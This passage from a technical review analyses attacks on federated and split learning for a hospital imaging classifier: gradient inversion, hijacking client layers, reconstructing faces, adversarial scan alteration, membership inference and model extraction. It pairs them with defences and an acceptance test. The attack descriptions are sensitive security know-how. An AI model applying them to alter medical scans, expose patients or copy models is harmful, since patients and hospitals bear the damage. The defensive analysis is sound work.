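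With 156 such rows, Fowl and colleagues expected to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images. That estimate may be low. If each image is equally likely to fall into any of 156 gaps, the chance that no other image shares its gap is $(155/156)^{63}$, or 67%.

Secure aggregation does not prevent this, since it only adds more images to the sum. Suppose the sum covers 4,096 images, or about 205 from each of the 20 hospitals. The operator can make one gap narrow enough to catch one image on average. That gap then has a 37% chance of catching exactly one, and the operator can try again in the next round.

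Boenisch and colleagues rescaled some of the model's existing weights so that each unit in a layer responds to very few images in the batch. This leaves the architecture unchanged, whereas an extra layer is easy to notice. They recovered more than half of the images exactly from batches of 100 ImageNet photographs, and more than 65% of the texts from batches of 100 film reviews. They assumed that the operator sees each client's update separately and has a small sample of similar data, perhaps a single batch. The operator can send the altered weights to one hospital in one round and unaltered weights to the other 19, so the shared model keeps improving. The hospitals would catch this if they compared hashes of the weights before training.

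Researchers disagree about how serious these attacks are in practice. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that the attacks are inherently limited and that basic monitoring often reveals them. They propose a simple check that a client can run on the received model before training. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly treats altered models as a separate, manageable problem because they leave anomalies that clients can detect.

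This defence works only if clients inspect the parameters they receive. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents a newer attack that changes only the parameters and requires just the range of the input values, not a sample of similar data. It assumes that clients train whatever model they receive. A careful hospital that can read the parameters probably has a good chance of noticing such an attack, but one that cannot read them has no way to check.

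For this reason, withholding the weights can make the attack easier. If the API serves only the finished model, the attack works as before during training. An enclave at the hospital looked like the most promising way to withhold every version, but it prevents the hospital from inspecting either the weights or the update. Remote attestation does not show that the weights are harmless. The program in the enclave would have to protect the hospital, for example by rejecting weights whose hash differs from the one other hospitals received, and by capping the size of the update and adding noise before it leaves the enclave.

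Systems like WW-FL avoid the problem because clients send secret-shared data and never compute an update, but clients must trust the servers not to collude. Split learning and distillation also stop the operator from sending a whole altered model, but each gives the operator another way to obtain the images.

### Hijacking the client's layers in split learning

In split learning, a hospital cannot directly tell what the server's gradients are training its own layers to do. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) exploited this to make a client's layers produce features that the server could turn back into images.

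The attacker needs a set of images of the same general kind as the client's. It uses them to train an encoder, which turns images into features, and a decoder, which turns those features back into images. It also trains a discriminator to distinguish the encoder's features from the client's. The attacker then discards the agreed task and sends the client gradients that train the client's layers to produce features the discriminator classifies as the encoder's. Once they do, the attacker can run the client's features through its decoder and see the client's images.

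The attack took about 1,000 training steps on handwritten digits and about 3,000 on faces. A hospital with 10,000 images in batches of 64 would complete 3,000 steps in about 19 passes through its data, which could easily happen in normal training. Pasquini and colleagues tested four depths of client network and found that a deeper one slowed the attack but hardly affected the final result. The attack also worked when the attacker's faces came from a different collection with a different mix of ages and ethnicities. Results were similar for two collections of skin images.

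Keeping the labels at the hospital doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need them. Averaging the front layers, as in split federated learning, doesn't help either. Pasquini and colleagues also examined a defence in which the client penalises features that correlate too closely with its images. This fails because the server controls the rest of the training signal and can scale it up until it outweighs the penalty.

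A hijacked client does not learn the real task, so a hospital can test for the attack by sending some images with deliberately wrong labels. An honest server would return unusual gradients for these images, whereas the original attack returns gradients that do not depend on the labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how later attacks adapted. SIA trains the real task alongside the hijacking. SplitSpy keeps a separate honest model, treats the images with the largest errors as probably mislabeled, and returns correct gradients for them.

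Some attacks require no tampering. In PCAT, which the same survey covers, the server trains a stand-in for the client's layers on a small dataset, using its own layers as a guide, and then trains another network to reverse the stand-in. The client receives correct gradients throughout, so it cannot detect the attack by checking them.

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) rates gradient checks as effective against hijacking and recommends measures such as added noise against reconstruction. SplitSpy is a reason to doubt that gradient checks are effective. Khan and Michalas (2025) found security gaps in existing defences in their review, *Oops!... They Stole it Again*. A hospital that uses split learning should therefore assume that a determined operator can see its training images.

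BlackFed sends back no gradients, so this attack would not work in its original form. But the hospital still adjusts its layers to reduce whatever loss the server reports, so false losses might also steer them, though probably more slowly.

### Recovering faces from shared predictions

In federated distillation, the server sees only each client's predictions on the shared images. *Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) showed that these predictions can still reveal what the people in a client's private photographs look like.

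The server trains its own model on the shared images, so it has both its own and the client's predictions for each image. It trains another network to reconstruct an image from such a pair of predictions. A client's model is more confident than the server's about people in the client's private photographs. The server therefore gives the reconstruction network the pair it would expect for a private photograph of a given person, with high confidence from the client's model and low confidence from its own, and the network produces a face.

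Takahashi and colleagues tested this on three collections of celebrity faces. They counted the attack as successful when the result was closer to the average of the target's private photographs than to the average for any other person. With ten clients using FedMD, a common form of distillation, the attack succeeded for 63.5% to 79.0% of the targets, compared with at most 10% for an earlier method. The server had an advantage because the shared images included pictures of the same people masked, blurred or at a much younger age. But it followed the protocol throughout, so clients had nothing suspicious to detect.

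The attack produces a typical image for each label and cannot recover an exact training photograph. In face recognition, each label is a person, so a typical image reveals what that person looks like. In the hospitals' classifier, each label is a diagnosis, so a typical image of pneumonia tells the operator little about any one patient. A rare disease is a greater concern because a hospital may have only one or two patients with it.

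### Hiding queries from the operator

After training, the hospitals still have to send images to the API. A hospital can first encrypt each image with its own key, using a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The operator then runs the model on the encrypted image and returns an answer that only the hospital can decrypt. This keeps the image private even if the operator is dishonest, but deep networks run slowly this way, as they do in encrypted training.

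Another option is to secret-share the queries, as in WW-FL. The prototype by Marx and colleagues uses Meta's CrypTen software, in which two servers do the computation and a third party supplies the random numbers needed for multiplication. This setup assumes that the two servers do not collude, that the third party is honest and that everyone follows the protocol. A server that breaks the protocol could return a wrong answer without the hospital noticing.

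Choosing three independent organisations may not be enough. If all three rented machines from the same cloud provider, that provider might be able to read every share.

Both methods still reveal which account sent a query and when, so the operators can enforce the 400-a-day limit. But the operators can no longer examine the images for signs of an attack.

### Checking the server's code and model

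An enclave on the server is much faster than either method, but the hospital needs to know what the program inside it does. As *Sharing without Showing* (2024) explains, users can read the source code, compile it themselves and use remote attestation to confirm that the same program is running.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a design for collecting statistics from many devices, in which each device makes three checks before sending any data. The device compares the hash of the running program with the published one. It checks the program's startup settings, because even the published program could do harm if configured badly. It also verifies that the enclave itself created the key material for the connection. Without this last check, an operator could pass on a genuine attestation but substitute its own key and read everything the device sends.

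Google's design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) also controls what happens to data after devices upload it. An attested component called the ledger holds the decryption keys. Before uploading, a device downloads a policy that states which computations may use its data and how much privacy loss they may cause. The device checks the policy against its own settings and verifies the ledger's attestation. The ledger then enforces the policy and tracks access to the data, so operators cannot simply decrypt the uploads for another purpose.

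The hospitals could use the same structure as that system, although they want an answer for each image instead of anonymous statistics. Their policy might allow the program to classify an image, return the answer and add one to the account's query count, but forbid it to store the image.

Attestation is useful only if someone competent has read the code, and they must read it again after every update. The hospitals also have to trust the chip maker, since the operator has physical possession of the machine.

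The hospitals also need to know which version of the model is answering. The operator can publish a hash of each version before using it, which commits the operator to those weights without revealing them. All 20 hospitals must see the same hash, so it belongs in a public record that the operator cannot change unnoticed.

A published hash does not prove that the API uses the matching model, because an operator could publish the hash of one version and answer with another. A program running in an enclave can link each answer to a version by hashing the weights as it loads them, then signing the answer and the hash together. Two hospitals can then confirm that their answers came from the same version. The hash does not show whether that version is any good, so someone still has to test it.

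### EIFL, which hides the model from the server

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) covers the opposite situation, in which clients are willing to share a model with one another but don't want the server to see it. The server adds up masked updates, as in secure aggregation, but only the clients can remove the masks from the total and recover the weights.

The clients also check that the server has added correctly. They hash the masked total and use the result to generate a list of random numbers, *V*, one for each parameter. Each client multiplies its own update $g_n$ by *V*, entry by entry, adds up the products and shares this single number under a mask. After removing the masks, the clients check the total *g*:

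$$V \cdot g = \sum_n V \cdot g_n.$$

Suppose three hospitals have the updates (12, 5), (30, 1) and (7, 4), and *V* is (3, 8). The updates' dot products with *V* are 76, 98 and 53, which add up to 227. The true total, (49, 10), also gives 227. If the server changed the total to (50, 10), the hash would change and so would *V*, say to (6, 2). The hospitals' dot products would then add up to 314, while the false total would give 320.

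Liao and colleagues argue that a forger would have to search through all possible lists of parameters. This seems too optimistic, because the check compares only one number. A server can test forgeries privately before it replies, and should need no more tries than that number has possible values. For a 16-bit number, that is at most 65,536 tries, so a real system should use much longer numbers.

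The check adds little work, taking about 0.13 of the roughly 2.1 seconds each client spent per round with 20 clients and a model of 100,000 parameters. Hiding the total from the server took less than a millisecond. For a network with 25 million parameters, which is 250 times larger, adding and removing the masks would take about seven minutes with the same prototype. In tests with 100 clients, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary federated averaging, mainly because EIFL rounds parameters to 16 bits.

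EIFL assumes that every client follows the protocol, but a single hospital could give the model to the operator. It suits a federation whose members trust one another more than they trust the operator. Clients of a model API cannot use EIFL's check, because it requires the weights.

### Keeping access if the operator refuses service

None of these methods can force an operator to answer queries. After a dispute over fees, for example, an operator could cut off one hospital or all 20. Hospitals without their own copy of the model therefore need a contract and preferably a backup.

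The backup can stay secret until the hospitals need it. The operator gives every hospital an encrypted copy of the weights and splits the decryption key into 20 pieces, so that any 14 pieces can rebuild the key but 13 reveal nothing about it. If the service ends, 14 hospitals can agree to open the file. They could also open it early, a risk the operator has to accept. The hospitals need someone independent to check, each time the model is updated, that the file contains the current version.

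## Testing for adversarial inputs and leaks about training data

The hospitals give up their copies of the model and trust the operator with more. In return, the model should be harder for any one of them to attack. Two kinds of attack are easiest for someone who holds the weights. Evasion attacks change an image slightly so that the trained model gives a wrong answer. The other kind extracts information about patients in the training data. An API makes both harder, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, so the operator has to measure it.

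### Using the gradient to alter an image

Suppose someone at one hospital wants scans of healthy patients to come back as diseased, to justify treatment that an insurer will pay for. With the weights, they can turn the method that trained the model against it. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the parameters to reduce the error. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to increase it. In the standard version, projected gradient descent, each step is

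$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is its correct label, and $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The attack moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original, so that a person is unlikely to notice the change.

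The changes are tiny, but there are so many that their effects can add up. Suppose a toy model multiplies each of an image's 150,528 values by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. The values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing every value by the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by 4.7, while choosing the directions at random typically moves it by only 0.012.

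Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how well such attacks work between clients. They divided each of three datasets among 40 clients, who trained a shared model. In one test, the attacker used the shared model itself to compute the changes to the images. In another, the attacker used a separately trained model, hoping that images that fooled it would also fool the shared model. They repeated both tests after adversarial training, in which clients add altered images with the correct labels to their training data. The table shows how often the shared model was right.

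| Dataset | Training | Unaltered inputs | Attack with the shared weights | Attack from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Ordinary | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CelebA (faces) | Ordinary | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | Adversarial | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| Fake News (articles) | Ordinary | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake News | Adversarial | 61% | 0% | 61% |

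On CIFAR-10, withholding the ordinary model's weights would have done little, because the surrogate worked almost as well. After adversarial training, withholding them made the difference between 30% and 77%. An operator who introduces an API should therefore consider adversarial training as well. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 13 percentage points, however, which may be too much for a medical classifier.

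These results could overstate or understate how well a hospital could attack the target model. The attacker's surrogate came from a full run of federated averaging with a different random seed, whereas a single hospital has only its own images. But the attacker never queried the target, which a hospital with an account can do.

A federation that releases weights can also make attacks harder by giving clients different models. Kim and colleagues combined adversarial training with giving each client its own blend of three shared models. On CIFAR-10, the resulting models correctly classified 66% of unaltered images and 48% of images altered by another client. Simply training each client's copy a little longer on local data also made it harder for other clients to fool, but reduced its accuracy.

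### Why a hospital can build a good surrogate

Altered images are more likely to transfer between models that have learned from similar data, and one hospital's scans are usually more like another's than anything an outsider could collect. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, offer a proof of this link. Let $w_A$ be the attacker's parameters, $w_V$ the victim's and $x'$ the altered image. They assume that the loss cannot change faster than some constant $\iota$ times the change in the parameters:

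$$|L(w_A, x') - L(w_V, x')| \le \iota\,\lVert w_A - w_V\rVert.$$

In this setting, the attacker and the victim both start each round from the same global model and then train on their own data. Each local step can move their models apart, by an amount that depends on how much their mixes of labels differ. When their data are similar, the parameters stay close, so an image with a high loss on the attacker's model will also have a high loss on the victim's. In tests on two image datasets, the gap between the losses tended to grow with the difference in label mix, though the rank correlations were moderate, at just over 0.4 and 0.5.

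The proof does not directly apply to an API, because a surrogate and the hidden model normally start from different parameters. Two networks can have very different weights and still produce nearly identical outputs. The surrogates that Kim and colleagues trained from a different random seed are better evidence that attacks transfer. But a hospital that still has a model version released before the switch to the API can start its surrogate from those parameters, which is much closer to the situation in the proof.

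A hospital has several advantages over an outsider. It has labeled scans, probably knows the architecture, and prepares images in the format the model expects. It can also use the model's answers to improve the surrogate.

Differences between hospitals' data offer little defence against adversarial inputs. When Xiong and colleagues gave clients different mixes of labels, models without adversarial training still classified fewer than 1% of the altered images correctly. With adversarial training, one network's accuracy under one attack was 48%, compared with 82% when the clients had similar data, because uneven data also made the shared model worse. Adding a filter that learns to weaken fragile features of the input raised accuracy from 48% to 53%. An operator could run a similar filter on images arriving at the API.

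Query limits hardly affect surrogate attacks, because the hospital does nearly all the work on its own machines and sends each altered image only once to see whether it works. If one altered image in five works, the hospital needs five queries on average to find one that does.

### Finding altered images from answers alone

If the API returns probabilities, an attacker can also estimate the gradient without a surrogate by making small random changes to the pixels, as BlackFed's clients do with parameters. In the toy model, a hospital that used a whole day's 2,000 queries on one image could move the total by about 0.3 this way, compared with 4.7 if it had the weights.

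Real attacks use the structure of images so that they need fewer queries. For example, if the attacker changes blocks of 8 by 8 pixels together, a colour image has only 2,352 values to test instead of 150,528. Even testing them one at a time, a hospital would need just over a day.

If the API returns only a label, a small change to an image usually leaves the output unchanged. The attacker can instead start from an image that already gets the desired wrong label and move it gradually towards the real scan, checking that the label stays wrong. These attacks often take thousands of queries per image. At 10,000 queries each, a hospital could alter 73 scans a year, which is too few to affect its routine work but enough for targeted fraud. Starting from an image that nearly fools a surrogate model can reduce the number of queries.

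During training in split learning, a client can backpropagate the gradient it receives from the server through its own layers to the input pixels. An attacker therefore gets the exact gradient for each step from one exchange with the server, so a 20-step attack takes 20 exchanges. BlackFed avoids this because it returns no gradients.

### Hiding the first layers with Pelta

Pelta is a defence for federations whose clients run the model on their own devices. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, designed it for phone-type enclaves, which may have only 30 MB of memory, while large image models often take up more than 500 MB. The enclave therefore holds only the first few operations of the model. If *h* is their output, the gradient that an attacker needs is

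$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

The attacker can obtain the second factor by reading the rest of the device's memory. The enclave hides the first factor and the weights and intermediate values from which the attacker could calculate it. Hiding only a middle layer would not help, because the device would still hold the correct gradients for the layers before it. Pelta therefore hides the same layers that split learning gives to clients.

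Queyrut and colleagues tested hiding the first layers of two image models, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, in an enclave. One of the two models, chosen at random, answers each query. The attack combined both models' gradients to alter CIFAR-10 images. The pair classified 27.2% of the altered images correctly with no layers hidden and 98.8% with the first layers of both models hidden, about the same as for random changes to the pixels. When only one model's first layers were hidden, the pair classified 49.7% or 46.4% correctly, depending on which model it was, because the attack still worked on the other. Protecting both models required up to 28.96 MB of enclave memory.

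*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* by Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) tested single models against five attacks, using images the models had originally classified correctly. The strongest attack reduced every unprotected model's accuracy to 0%. With the first layers hidden, accuracy was between 57% and 91% on CIFAR-10 and between 67% and 87% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Convolutional networks generally did worse than transformers. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the gradient just after a convolutional network's first layers still carries some of the image's layout.

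These results come from simulations that withheld the hidden values from the attacker but did not run the models in an enclave. The attacker also replaced the missing factor only crudely, using random weights to stretch the visible gradient back to the size of the image. A stronger attacker could train a substitute for the hidden layers, or guess their weights if the model builds on a public one. Earlier research showed that defences that hide gradients are vulnerable to such substitutes. Both Pelta papers leave these attacks to future work.

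Queyrut and colleagues also state that Pelta offers no protection against attacks that use only the model's answers. This is a serious gap for the hospitals, because a client with Pelta can query its local copy without limit. At 1,000 images a second, it could test all 150,528 pixel values one at a time in two and a half minutes, instead of the 75 days needed through the API. The hospitals would do better to put the whole model in an enclave that counts queries, since their servers can have much larger enclaves than phones can.

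### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, so they learn only that the person was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, membership reveals a diagnosis, but for a general collection of chest scans it reveals little. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) notes that researchers mostly use membership inference as a stand-in for more serious leaks, because it is simple to define and measure.

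The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on examples it trained on. A classifier's loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a hospital that knows the diagnosis and gets probabilities from the API can compute the loss with one query.

In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights add nothing to the loss. As Suri and colleagues explain, the proof assumes that training produces parameters *w* with a probability proportional to

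$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(w, z_i)\Big),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if record $z_i$ was in the training data and 0 if it was not, $\ell$ is the loss, and *T* reflects how random the training is. To test record $z_1$, one compares the probability of *w* with and without that record. With the other records fixed, their terms in the sum cancel, which leaves

$$\ln \frac{p(w \mid m_1 = 1)}{p(w \mid m_1 = 0)} = -\frac{\ell(w, z_1)}{T} + c,$$

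where *c* does not depend on *w*. The only thing the attacker needs from the trained model is its loss on the record. The constant *c* reflects the loss that models typically have on this record when they have not trained on it. An attacker can estimate it by training models on similar data, which hospitals have.

For example, suppose *T* is 1, models not trained on a certain scan have a loss of 2.1 on it, and the federation's model has a loss of 0.1. The odds that the scan was in the training data then rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. An attacker who thought the chance was 50% would now put it at 88%.

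Suri and colleagues argue that the assumption does not fit ordinary training. It describes a special procedure that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, takes a finite number of steps, often large ones. For this method, they derive a score that depends on the loss and on terms containing

$$H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(w, z_1),$$

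where *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. This expression estimates how strongly the record pulls on the parameters. Computing it requires the weights. An attack based on the formula did better in simple settings than the best earlier attacks, including others that used the weights.

It's unclear how much access to the weights helps an attacker against a large classifier. The attack's formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which has 625 trillion entries for a network with 25 million parameters, so an attacker can't write it out and has to approximate products with its inverse. The formula also involves the rest of the training data, which a hospital could only estimate from its own. The derivation assumes, among other things, that removing one record changes neither the minimum loss nor the Hessian. Some earlier experiments found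 that the weights gave attackers a negligible advantage. For now, an operator can expect an API to remove some unknown part of the risk, but not to stop attacks based on loss.

The operator could return only labels, which would prevent anyone from computing the loss but would also hide the model's confidence from doctors. Membership inference would still be possible, because small alterations to an image tend to change the label less often if the model trained on that image. An attacker can therefore send slightly altered copies of a scan and count how often the label stays the same. With 50 copies per scan, a hospital could test 40 scans a day, compared with 2,000 when the API returns probabilities.

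### Comparing successive versions

The weights of a trained model combine the effects of all its training data, but the difference between two successive versions comes only from the training between them. A hospital that receives both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other and compare the result with the gradient of the loss on a particular scan. If that scan was used in the latest round, the weights will tend to have moved in a direction that reduces its loss.

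Each client's data leaves a clearer trace in the combined update when fewer clients contribute. Zhao and colleagues write that federations of organisations typically choose 5 to 10 clients per round. If only five hospitals take part in a round, any one of them can subtract its own contribution and be left with the combined contribution of just four others.

Through an API, the hospital can send the same scan before and after an update. If the probability of the correct diagnosis rises from 0.60 to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05. If the answers for comparable scans barely change, this scan, or one very like it, was probably in the new data. When a patient withdraws consent and the operator retrains the model without their scan, a sudden increase in the loss on that scan can also reveal that it was removed.

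Comparing the model's outputs before and after an update takes only two queries per scan when the API returns probabilities, but the attacker has to send the first query before the update. Retiring old versions promptly therefore limits the attack to scans the attacker has already tested. However, hospitals may want to keep using an old version that they have validated, which would let an attacker query both versions at any time. A safer measure is to update less often. Federated averaging may expose 500 versions, one for each round, whereas an API could change versions four times a year, with each change combining many rounds of training across all 20 hospitals.

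### Adding noise to the training or to the answers

Fewer queries and fewer versions slow leaks down, but they don't put a firm limit on what an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does. A procedure *M* satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

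The result can change an attacker's odds that a person was in the data by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure, $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure.

The operator can add the noise during training or to each answer. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes a version of private training in which each client adds a little noise to its own update, so the hospitals don't have to rely on the operator to add it. If the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, each of the 20 hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{20}$, or about 2.2. That gives a single update only weak protection, so the hospitals still need secure aggregation to keep the operator from seeing updates separately. They also have to rely on one another to add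 their share of the noise. If five hospitals add none, the standard deviation of the total falls to 8.7.

The API computes every answer from such a model without going back to the patients' data, so the limit holds no matter how many queries anyone sends, and even if someone steals the weights. It also covers every intermediate version of the model, as long as the stated epsilon counts all the rounds.

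Private training reduces accuracy most in large neural networks, which need more noise. To limit this loss, NIST suggests training the model on public data first and then fine-tuning it privately. Language models trained this way have been nearly as accurate as models trained without privacy. The hospitals could start with a network trained on public images, although people in the public data would get no protection.

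If the operator instead trains the model normally and adds noise to each answer, every answer uses up some privacy. With fresh noise each time, an attacker could send the same scan 100 times, average the answers and reduce the noise tenfold. At an epsilon of 0.1 per answer, simple addition gives a total for a hospital's 2,000 daily answers of

$$2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 200.$$

A result called advanced composition gives a smaller total for *k* answers if one accepts a small additional failure probability $\delta$:

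$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is 21.5 + 21.0, or about 42.

Neither total offers real protection, because even $e^{42}$ is more than a billion billion. To keep one day's total at 1, the operator would have to reduce each answer's epsilon to about 0.0045.

The noise would then make the answers useless. In one design, each of the 20 hospitals trains its own model, and the API adds noise to the number of models that vote for "disease". A patient treated at one hospital can change only one vote. An epsilon of 0.1 requires noise with an average size of 10 votes, enough to push a unanimous vote of 20 below half about 18% of the time. At an epsilon of 0.0045, this would happen 48% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. With 1,000 clients, noise of 10 votes would hardly matter, but the privacy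 budget would run out just as quickly. Each hospital expects 2,000 answers a day, so of the two options, only private training is realistic.

### An acceptance test

Before the hospitals agree to an API, an independent tester should attack the same model twice, once with access to the weights and once through the API. The tester needs everything a hostile hospital would have, including several thousand labeled scans, the architecture, any version of the model the operator has already released and, if the system uses split learning, the client's layers.

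| Attack | With the weights | Through the API | Queries per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Gradient steps on the model itself | Surrogate, answers only, and the two combined | 1, 400 and 2,000 |
| Membership inference | Loss and gradients | Loss from probabilities, or stability of the label | 1 and 50 |
| Version comparison | Difference between the weights | Answers before and after an update | 2 |

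To test evasion, the tester could take 500 scans that the model classifies correctly, limit how much an attack can change each pixel, and report how many scans each attack makes the model misclassify within each query budget. At 2,000 queries per scan, this takes up to a million queries, or 500 days of one hospital's allowance. The operator must therefore provide a test copy of the API that counts queries without refusing them. With 500 scans, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If an attack fails on all 500, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

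To test for membership inference, the tester needs scans that were in the training data and others from the same hospitals that were not. If the second group came from elsewhere, the attack might succeed only because the scanners differ. The tester should report how many training scans the attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the others. An average over all scans could be close to chance even if the attack identifies 20 patients with near certainty and does no better than chance on the rest.

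An attack that uses the weights should do at least as well as one through the API, since a tester with the weights can also compute every answer the API would give. If it does worse, the tester has used a weak attack and should find a better one before comparing results. If evasion then succeeds on 95% of scans with the weights and 90% through the API, the API gives little protection against evasion, and the operator should try adversarial training before relying on the API.

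The tester should repeat all the tests after adding any defence, because a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, Queyrut and colleagues point out that adversarial training can help a malicious server reconstruct a client's training examples.

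## Estimating how many queries it takes to copy the model

A hospital that wants to leave the federation and keep or sell the classifier needs a surrogate good enough to replace the original. Building one from the model's answers is called model extraction. This is a stricter requirement than in evasion attacks, where the surrogate only has to share the target's weak points. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how closely the copy must match the original and on what the attacker already has.

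### What counts as a copy

The strictest standard is exact recovery, which means finding the target's weights, or other weights that give the same answer to every input. There are always many such sets, because reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's answers. A layer with 20 hidden units has roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders.

A looser standard is agreement, or fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label, right or wrong. The loosest is equal accuracy on the task. Suppose the hospitals' classifier is right on 90 of 100 test scans. If a copy is also right on 90 but gets a different ten wrong, the two models agree on only 80.

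A hospital that only wants diagnoses needs an accurate copy. Someone preparing altered images or looking for traces of particular patients needs a copy that agrees with the target, because they want to know how the target behaves. Recovering the parameters exactly gives an attacker everything that releasing them would have.

### Solving for the weights

Exact recovery is easy for some simple models. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability *p*:

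$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

The attacker chose *x* and the API returned *p*, so each answer is a linear equation in which only *w* and *b* are unknown. A model with 30 features has 31 unknowns, so 31 answers are enough to find them all, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

For example, the attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a model with two features and gets back 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The left-hand sides of the equations are then 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first equation gives *b* = 0.5, and subtracting *b* from the other two left-hand sides gives weights of 2 and −1.

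Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this on a range of public datasets in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the targets on every input they tested. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a model trained on a million patients takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services of Amazon and BigML. One logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

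Rounding the probabilities makes the equations less exact. If the API returns 0.99, the true value lies between 0.985 and 0.995, and the left-hand side could be anything from 4.2 to 5.3. But if it returns 0.50, the left-hand side is within 0.02 of zero, so an attacker can avoid much of the rounding error by choosing inputs about which the model is unsure.

Neural networks also return probabilities that depend on their weights, but the equations are not linear. An attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers, and the search can settle on weights that fit imperfectly. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the target on 98.2% of test inputs when they used half as many queries as parameters, and on 99.96% when they used five times as many queries as parameters (11,125).

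At five queries per parameter, copying a network with 25 million parameters would take 125 million queries, or about 171 years of one hospital's allowance. Attackers therefore usually imitate deep networks by training a surrogate on the target's answers to realistic inputs. The surrogate only has to behave like the target on the kinds of input that matter, which can take far fewer queries than the target has parameters.

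Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a face-recognition model for 40 people that had 412,160 parameters. With 41,216 queries, they built a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by about 0.001. They then used the copy offline to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original would have taken about 800,000 queries. At 2,000 queries a day, that would take 400 days, compared with 21 days to build the copy.

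### What richer answers give away

An API that returns only labels gives an attacker less information per query. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs, but in some cases they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Gradients give away much more than probabilities. Suppose the operator's part of a split network were just a logistic regression on the client's features. The gradient of the loss with respect to those features is

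$$\nabla_x L = (p - y)\,w,$$

where *y* is the label, 0 or 1, that the client sends along with the features. A dishonest client can send the same features twice with different labels. It gets back $p\,w$ and $(p-1)\,w$, and the difference between them is *w*. Comparing the lengths of $p\,w$ and *w* gives *p*, and the earlier equation then gives *b*. Two gradients therefore reveal the whole model, whether it has 30 features or 150,528.

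This trick does not extend to deep networks. Earlier research found that gradients alone reveal the products of a two-layer network's weights only up to their signs, and an attacker also needs predictions to determine the signs. But gradients can still help an attacker train a good imitation.

### Copying a split model when the server blocks predictions

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tested how well a client can copy the model from gradients alone. The server returned no labels or probabilities, only the gradients that clients need to train the front layers. The attacker knew the front layers completely, but knew only the architecture of the server's layers, not their weights.

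The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image network that labels CIFAR-10's small photographs with 91.89% accuracy. Li and colleagues devised five attacks, all of which start from the known front layers and train a substitute for the server's layers.

- Craft-ME starts from random noise and uses the server's gradients to change it until the server's loss for a chosen label is low. The attacker then trains the substitute on many such images and their labels.
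- GAN-ME trains a second network to generate these images.
- GM-ME uses real photographs of other kinds of object and trains the substitute to return the same gradients as the server.
- Train-ME simply trains the substitute on some of the original training images and sends no queries.
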